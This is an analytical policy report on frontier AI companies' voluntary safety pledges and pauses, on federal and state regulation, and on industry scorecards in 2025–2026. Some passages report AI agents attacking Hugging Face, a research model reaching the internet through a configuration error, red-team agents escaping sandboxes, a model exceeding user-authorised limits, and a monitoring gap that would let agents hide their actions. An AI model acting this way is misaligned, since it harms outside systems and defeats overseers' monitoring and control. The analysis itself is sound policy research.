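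The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August, weeks after the breaches, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June order had set officials this task before the breaches, so the framework did not originate as a response to them. The order gave officials 60 days, which ended on 1 August, and they finished two days late.

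The framework is unlikely to have guided what companies did next, unless officials shared it with them privately. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework. The administration had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

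OpenAI announced its partial pause of Astra on 7 August, 18 days after tracing the attack to its agents, and disclosed its other training pauses on 18 August. By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced that it had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

All of these measures concerned training and testing inside the company. The June order covers a model's last weeks before release and does not apply to them. Anthropic had also dropped its pause pledge in February, so it had no commitment to stop, but OpenAI's framework called for a halt if Astra proved to be Critical.

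Federal guidance on such incidents came only in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents undermine an operator's controls during training or evaluation. The three agencies recommended watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. OpenAI had already announced closer monitoring and a rule on pausing suspicious activity in August.

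### Calls for rules and a second pause

Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, about whether the industry might benefit from slowing or pausing development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the companies had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

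The calls became more specific in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, six days after releasing Astra. Three days later, Dario Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators straight away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

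Trump, however, had rejected guardrails by 14 September, arguing that AI needed none except a strong and smart president. A company trying only to please the White House would not have asked for binding rules that week, and one that feared such rules had little reason to think they were close. This leaves two plausible motives for the calls. The leaders may have been worried about their own models, or they may have wanted a law that would slow their rivals as well. The second motive partly depends on the first, since a company that saw no reason to slow down would not need its rivals to do so, unless it wanted to burden smaller competitors.

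On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI said the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

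OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, the company claimed only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder ways. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

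OpenAI therefore chose when to pause, what to repair and when to restart, as it had in August. But the pause stopped reinforcement learning and the company's own use of its best models for 11 days, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have done something less disruptive.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the reason was internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what users had authorised. Holding back a finished flagship is among the most expensive safeguards a company can adopt, and the one companies would be expected to abandon first if the competition account is right. OpenAI did not stop releasing models altogether, as it later issued a system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

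On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the companies knew of the inquiry over the summer, they had another reason to be careful. Because the FTC can act against companies that mislead the public, an inquiry may push companies to keep their published promises but discourage them from publishing more.

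### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, although Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

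The companies and the administration met again on 3 December to agree dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
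| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

One aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This closely describes the summer's incidents, which suggests that they influenced the accord more than it influenced how the companies responded to them.

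Dates and outside auditors make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had neither. But the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". A company that hires its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees, and the reported milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

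### Testing without published results

The government's testing center, CAISI, was poorly placed to fill that gap. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The director appointed in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, members of Congress asked why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

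Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more of both, which suggests that the company was not trying to avoid scrutiny, though a weak and friendly tester may also suit a developer better than a strong regulator.

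In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency's director both sets the classified threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would add time and cost, but she thinks both are manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts, staff and secure facilities.

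Tests of a finished model can also miss what went wrong in July. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake made along the way. More companies had agreed to government testing by late 2026 than in 2024, but the public learned less from it.

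### Incidents, capabilities or federal pressure

| Period in 2026 | Company restraint | Problem just before it | Nearest federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some Astra work and some reinforcement learning, and delays its largest training run | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical rating | Unpublished testing framework, 3 August |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training | Breaches disclosed on 30 July | The same framework |
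| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A research model reaches the internet | Accord signed on 29 September |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeds its authority in tests | Accord; FTC inquiry confirmed on 30 September |

Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case, because it began with a containment failure and ended once the company had made repairs. It started nine days before Trump signed the accord, which included no request to stop training. OpenAI restarted two days after the signing, but the repairs adequately explain that date.

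The comparison between companies points the same way. The accord applied to six companies, and any of the leading developers could have feared a shutdown like the one in June. Yet the only known training pauses that summer and autumn were at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed breaches by their own agents. If federal pressure alone explained the pauses, we would expect similar caution at Google and xAI. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, and Anthropic was the company whose products the government had just switched off.

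New capabilities are harder to separate from incidents, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. But capabilities explain some things that incidents cannot. The companies were talking about slowing down before July, and OpenAI gave the possible Critical rating as its reason for pausing Astra work on 7 August. Capabilities also help explain the government's renewed interest. The Next Web describes the cybersecurity clearinghouse in the June order as a direct response to Anthropic's Mythos, which had shown that AI can find software flaws faster than people can patch them. If better models caused the incidents, the companies' fears and the federal attention, all three would rise together even if Washington had no influence on the companies.

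Federal pressure may still have affected how companies released their models. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, which resembles the early access for trusted partners in the June order. The restriction came less than three months after Anthropic had lost two products over a suspected weakness in similar safeguards. But OpenAI had already listed trusted access among its possible safeguards in April 2025, when federal interest was at its lowest, so the idea predated Trump's order.

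The president's refusal to accept binding guardrails weakens, but does not remove, the case for a regulatory threat in the usual sense. Companies could have expected rules from Congress or a later president, and several states had already passed laws. They had also seen in June that an administration opposed to regulation could still take a product off the market overnight. Fear of that kind of intervention gives companies a reason to avoid embarrassing failures, but it is a poor reason to ask for a general law unless they think clear rules would be safer than unpredictable orders.

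An incident can also affect a company's decision in two ways at once, which limits what any timeline can show. In the earlier model, a company keeps a safeguard if b + pL is at least c. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a training pause costs 7 and L is 20. Suppose also that an attack by a company's own agents alarms staff and customers, which raises b from 3 to 5, and that it raises the chance of regulation p from 0.05 to 0.15.

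- Before the attack, the company compares 3 + 1 = 4 with 7 and does not pause.
- If only b rises, it compares 5 + 1 = 6 with 7 and does not pause.
- If only p rises, it compares 3 + 3 = 6 with 7 and does not pause.
- If both rise, it compares 5 + 3 = 8 with 7 and pauses.

In that case the company's alarm and the federal threat are both necessary, and dividing the credit between them makes no sense.

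Incidents that stayed private would be more informative, because they could alarm a company without alarming federal officials. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review that began after the July attack. If it published when each incident happened, when it noticed, and whether it stopped any work as a result, outsiders could see how it behaves without outside scrutiny.

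## What industry-wide scorecards show

Reporters and campaigners drew attention to particular incidents and rewritten policies in 2025 and 2026, but individual cases can give a lopsided picture of an industry. Researchers can guard against this by asking every company the same questions and scoring the answers. Three scorecards cover voluntary safeguards or the disclosures that let outsiders check them. Detecting an effect of the lost federal threat requires comparable scores from before and after January 2025, and each of the three scorecards falls short of this in a different way.

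### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting a phrase from the pledges. Two authors separately answered every question for all 16 signatories and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked.

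Companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months earlier. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

Being a large developer near the frontier seems to matter more than signing early. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than most of the later group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case some of the high scores reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

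Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Many earned these points by default because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives their average score as 17%, but the results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table of scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored zero. Either figure is the lowest of the eight averages.

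A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so a low security score does not prove that its model weights were easy to steal. Secrecy is harder to justify for safety reports, because companies promised to publish them. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Public evidence that companies kept the more demanding promises was therefore already limited while Biden was in office, and finding equally limited evidence in 2026 would not show a retreat.

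The study covers a single date, so it provides only a baseline, but one of its questions is easy to ask again. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements with the institute's successor in May 2026, so by the same rule four of the 16 signatories would now earn the point. This increase is on only one of 30 questions, and federal interest in frontier models had returned by the time those two companies signed.

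### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses) on an index of 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the enforcement of usage rules. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, which borrowed the index's method. Agreement between the two scorecards is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected teams had produced them.

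The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies twice before the revocation and once after it. In October 2023, the average across 10 companies was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 companies on the same 100 questions about six months later, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 41. That is 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), so whether transparency fell after the revocation depends on which earlier edition is used for comparison.

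The 2024 average is a doubtful baseline because the researchers changed how they collected information that year. In 2023 they searched for what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, in which the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Researchers wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Reports by the researchers scored about half as high as reports by companies, partly because outsiders cannot find information that a company has not published.

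The indicators also changed in 2025, when only nine of the 100 stayed the same and 55 were new. The team made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Finally, the sample changed. The team scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time, and all four were below average. The other nine companies averaged 49, down from about 55 in 2024. Their average fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the full sample.

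| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Not in the 2023 edition |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Not in the 2023 edition |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | +10 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | +1 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | +27 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | −13 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | −23 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Not in the 2023 edition |

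Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024. The small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could easily come from the stricter questions. The falls at OpenAI and Meta are more convincing evidence of reduced disclosure, because both companies wrote their own reports in both years and Wan and colleagues identify information that each stopped disclosing. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. It had also explained how staff and automated systems detected misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user, but it gave much less detail for its o3 model. Meta listed the kinds of harmful request it considered for Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

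Much of the missing information has little to do with safety, and the White House commitments did not require it. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Both reasons would apply under any president. Scores rose at IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, and business customers have more use for details about data and risks than chatbot users do.

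The safety indicators are mixed. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google's absence from that list is consistent with its three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But eight of the 13 companies now disclosed how they protected model weights, whereas the White House study had found evidence of such protection at only five or six of its 16 companies. The samples differ, and Wan and colleagues say their index prompted some of the new disclosures. Still, there is no sign that the protection of model weights, where companies had scored worst in 2024, got worse after the revocation.

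### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index uses expert judgement instead of yes-or-no answers. The institute collects evidence on each company, and an outside panel awards grades from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) dates the first edition to December 2024, while the institute's own list of past editions dates it to November. On either date, the first grades came shortly before the revocation.

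The institute has graded more companies in each edition, from six in the first to seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. It has also changed the panel, and only four of the seven experts who graded companies in July 2026 had done so a year earlier. Because each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence, replacing three of them could affect a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing.

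The second edition does not suggest a general collapse in the first six months after the revocation. Hardin reports that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind since the first edition, partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and giving the institute more information. In December 2025, grades for current harms fell considerably. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributes much of that fall to incidents involving ChatGPT, and the panel urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. A grade can therefore drop because a product hurt people, even if the company withdrew no safeguards.

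| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

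Some of these grades depend on small differences. A C+ requires 2.3 on the institute's scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and Meta cleared the D+ threshold by the same margin. Both columns date from after the revocation, so comparing them cannot show its effect.

Missing information probably lowers some grades too. The institute supplements public documents with a survey, and the four companies that did not answer it in 2026 have the four lowest scores. Some of them may be careless about safety, but the panel would find it hard to tell them apart from companies that keep good practices private. Information sharing also accounts for ten of the 37 indicators.

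Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent panel members share its concerns. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the July 2025 results that legally binding standards were the only solution. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

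Harsh grading lowers every grade, but it creates a downward trend only if the graders become harsher over time, which they may have done. The panel applies absolute standards, so an expert who grows more worried as models improve may expect stronger safeguards from the same company a year later. A company that kept all its safeguards could then get a lower grade.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the institute penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It told Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

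The objection has some force, because a developer cannot monitor or block misuse of a model running on someone else's computers and will struggle to earn credit for such safeguards. But a developer can test a model before releasing its weights and publish a safety framework, and Mistral had no published framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek also release model weights, and both scored higher than Mistral. Medium 3, the Mistral flagship that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, had closed weights, and Mistral earned no points for disclosing how it had built the model.

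### Companies outside the United States

Foreign companies seem a natural comparison group. If the federal threat had kept safeguards in place, its withdrawal should have affected American companies more than foreign ones. A method called difference-in-differences would subtract the change in foreign companies' scores from the change in American companies' scores, which would remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as stricter questions.

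Of the three scorecards, only the Transparency Index has enough data to compare the changes at American and foreign companies, and the result is implausible. Only two foreign companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. Mistral fell by 37 points and Israel's AI21 Labs by less than 10, for an average fall of between 19 and 23. The seven American companies fell by an average of about 1 point. Subtracting the American fall from the foreign one implies that withdrawing the threat of regulation made American companies about 18 to 22 points more transparent than they would otherwise have been. Leaving out IBM and Writer, whose scores rose, increases the American fall to 11 points, which is still much smaller than the foreign one.

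Mistral accounts for most of this. That year, its flagship also went from an open model to a closed one, and it stopped writing its own report for the index. The regulatory threat it faced was growing, because the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice in full, yet had the lowest score of any company that did. This is weak evidence against the idea that approaching regulation reliably makes companies more open, although Wan and colleagues think the code came too late to affect the 2025 scores.

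The Chinese companies are no better as a comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no Transparency Index scores from before 2025. In the AI Safety Index, Hardin notes that self-governance and information sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment. Their grades are therefore weak evidence of what those companies do voluntarily.

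Even with a larger sample, competition between foreign and American developers could distort the comparison. If the withdrawal encouraged American companies to move faster, Mistral and DeepSeek would have felt the pressure too. Subtracting the foreign companies' change in scores from the American companies' change would then remove part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

### Trends that survive the checks

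The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges. This is the best-supported decline, and readers can check it in the companies' own documents without relying on the panel's grades. Anthropic is the clearest case and Meta the most debatable, since Meta still promises to wait for working safeguards.

Even here, the changes in companies' pledges do not line up neatly with Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Meta published its pledge in February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and softened it 14 months later under the same administration. The other three companies had made their pledges before the revocation but rewrote them at different times between April 2025 and February 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it recorded the weaker promises but not the pauses in training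 and testing that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that August.

The institute describes a second retreat between 2024 and 2026, when the same four companies went from banning military uses to seeking defence work. This overstates Google's earlier position, because its 2018 principles ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The institute is right about the general direction, but by its own dates the change began before Trump returned to office.

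OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores in the White House study at the end of 2024. They also led the AI Safety Index in July 2026, which used different graders and a different method. Cumming reported in December 2025 that the gap between these three and the others was growing. If the federal threat had been the main thing separating careful companies from careless ones, the gap should have narrowed when the threat receded.

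Fewer companies wrote reports for the Transparency Index in 2025, but five answered the AI Safety Index survey that December and five did in 2026. Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest in the survey at first. The Transparency Index covers many commercial details, such as data sources and training costs, while the safety survey covers matters like whistleblower protection and outside testing. The companies seem to have become more guarded about their commercial secrets but not generally less willing to discuss safety.

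## Comparing the cases and the other pressures on the companies

The scorecards are too inconsistent to show whether anything changed in January 2025, but individual decisions have firmer dates, and companies usually gave reasons for them. The table lists thirteen of these decisions in date order. The cost column is a rough judgement of what the company gave up by keeping or adopting the safeguard, since companies rarely publish such figures.

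| Safeguard | Company | Date | Time since the revocation | Outcome | Cost to the company | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety frameworks | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 | February 2025 | 2–3 weeks | New adoption, promised in 2024 | Low while no model was near a threshold | Seoul commitments (Meta) |
| Ban on weapons work | Google | 4 February 2025 | 15 days | Retreat | High: defence contracts | General-purpose technology; global competition |
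| Public list of White House commitments | Anthropic | Late February 2025 | 5–6 weeks | Persistence, after a removal | Almost nothing | "This isn't a change in substance" |
| Safety report at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 9 weeks | Retreat, if earlier reports were prompt | Moderate: a later launch | "Experimental" release |
| Safety report, GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | About 12 weeks | Retreat | Moderate | "Not a frontier model" |
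| Safeguards that do not depend on rivals | OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 12 weeks | Retreat | High once a model is dangerous | More frontier developers; faster releases |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic | May 2025 | 4 months | Persistence | High | Could not show that its models posed a low weapons risk |
| Sharing models with the US government | OpenAI, Anthropic | June 2025 | 4 months | Persistence | Moderate | None known |
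| Stronger safeguards on ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | July 2025 | 6 months | Persistence | Moderate | High capability in biology |
| Pause pledge | Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | 13 months | Retreat | Very high near a threshold | Unclear thresholds; political climate; too hard to meet alone |
| Sharing models with the US government | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | 5 May 2026 | 15 months | New adoption | Moderate | None known |
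| Pauses in training and testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | August–September 2026 | 18–20 months | New adoption | High | Breaches by their own agents; possible Critical rating |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Late September 2026 | 20 months | New adoption | Very high | Exceeded its authority in tests, according to press reports |

The table omits Meta's second framework, from April 2026, because Meta softened the wording on pausing but tightened most other terms.

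### What the retreats have in common

In all five retreats, the company removed or weakened a provision that could have made it give up a launch, a contract or a stretch of training. None of the companies scrapped a whole safety programme. Google still has AI principles, OpenAI still has a framework, and Anthropic publishes more about its risks than before.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all mentioned competition when they rewrote their published promises. None of them cited the end of Biden's order, although Anthropic came close when it blamed the political climate. The order had not required any of the five safeguards.

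The dates favour the threat explanation at first sight, because four of the five retreats came within 13 weeks of the revocation. If five retreats had fallen at random over the 88 weeks to the end of September 2026, the chance that at least four would land in the first 13 would be

5 × (13/88)^4 × (75/88) + (13/88)^5 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 500. But that figure makes the pattern look much stronger than it is. OpenAI made two of the decisions in the same month, so they are hardly independent, and Google's late report may not have been a change of habit. Counting OpenAI's two as one and leaving out Google's report gives two early retreats out of three, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Starting the count on the day of the revocation also excludes earlier lapses, such as OpenAI's three-month delay in reporting on GPT-4o. And reporters and campaigners were watching for retreats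 in the spring of 2025, so they were more likely to find them then.

Almost all of the safeguards that lasted also let the company release its model. Anthropic launched its ASL-3 models with filters, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with extra protections. Government testers could recommend changes but could not block a release. The clearest exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a finished flagship model.

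### Governments that kept up the pressure

Trump removed the nearest prospect of federal rules for frontier models, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that other federal regulators, such as the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration, kept issuing AI guidance in their own fields. A bigger problem for the test is that two other sources of binding rules, the European Union and the US states, became stronger over the same period.

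| Law | Signed or adopted | Starts to apply | Main demands on the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Safety, transparency and copyright duties |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each frontier model by its release; report serious incidents within 15 days |
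| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit and incident reports within 72 hours |

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies meet the European duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a signatory can show that it complies with the law by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign still has to demonstrate compliance in other ways.

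The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Two weeks later xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

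Whether a company signed the code is mostly evidence of how it prefers to deal with the regulator, and only weak evidence of how careful it was. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter but had a weak framework, while Meta rejected the code and later added loss of control, one of the main risks the code covers, to its own framework.

In the United States, the threat of state regulation overlapped with the threat of federal regulation. Legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, thirteen days before Trump revoked Biden's order. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. When he signed SB 53, he argued that California should shape policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The federal withdrawal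 gave states a reason to act and so helped to replace the federal threat with a state one.

New York's law requires the largest developers to adhere to the frameworks they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the March amendments brought New York's law into line with California's. Illinois went further by requiring audits, and it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That fairly describes their reach, but the laws mostly require companies to disclose their practices and follow their own rules, and they do not set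 a common level of safety.

### Attempts to block the state laws

Some of the companies that had made voluntary promises lobbied against state regulation of AI. The 2025 Republican budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

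Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws, and he told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States that had them could lose some federal broadband money.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York and Illinois both completed their AI laws after the president signed this order. By late November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

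Federal pressure did have some effect in smaller states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on challenges to it from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC considers the new law much weaker.

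Congress has moved the other way since the summer. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican.

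The period of weak federal threat that makes the comparison possible therefore lasted less than two years. The threat of regulation had begun to return by the time companies agreed dates for the White House accord on 3 December, a month after the election. A company that hires an outside auditor now may be doing so because of what next year's Congress might do.

### When a kept safeguard stops being evidence

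In the earlier model, a company that keeps a safeguard shows only that its private benefit b is at least c − pL, the running cost minus the expected loss avoided.

A law weakens that inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework costs 0.5 a year to maintain, that dropping it would now cost 2 in fines and bad press, and that the chance of enforcement is 0.9. A company that considered its framework a nuisance would still keep it, so the observer can infer only that b is at least 0.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3.

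Keeping a framework therefore revealed very little about the motives of companies covered by SB 53 from January 2026, and not much more in the months before, when they could see the law coming. The same applies to safety reports, because California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires one before or at the release of a new model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Google would break the law if it repeated its three-week delay with such a model. OpenAI's prompt reporting in 2026 is so weaker evidence of its goodwill than its return to same-day reports in August 2025.

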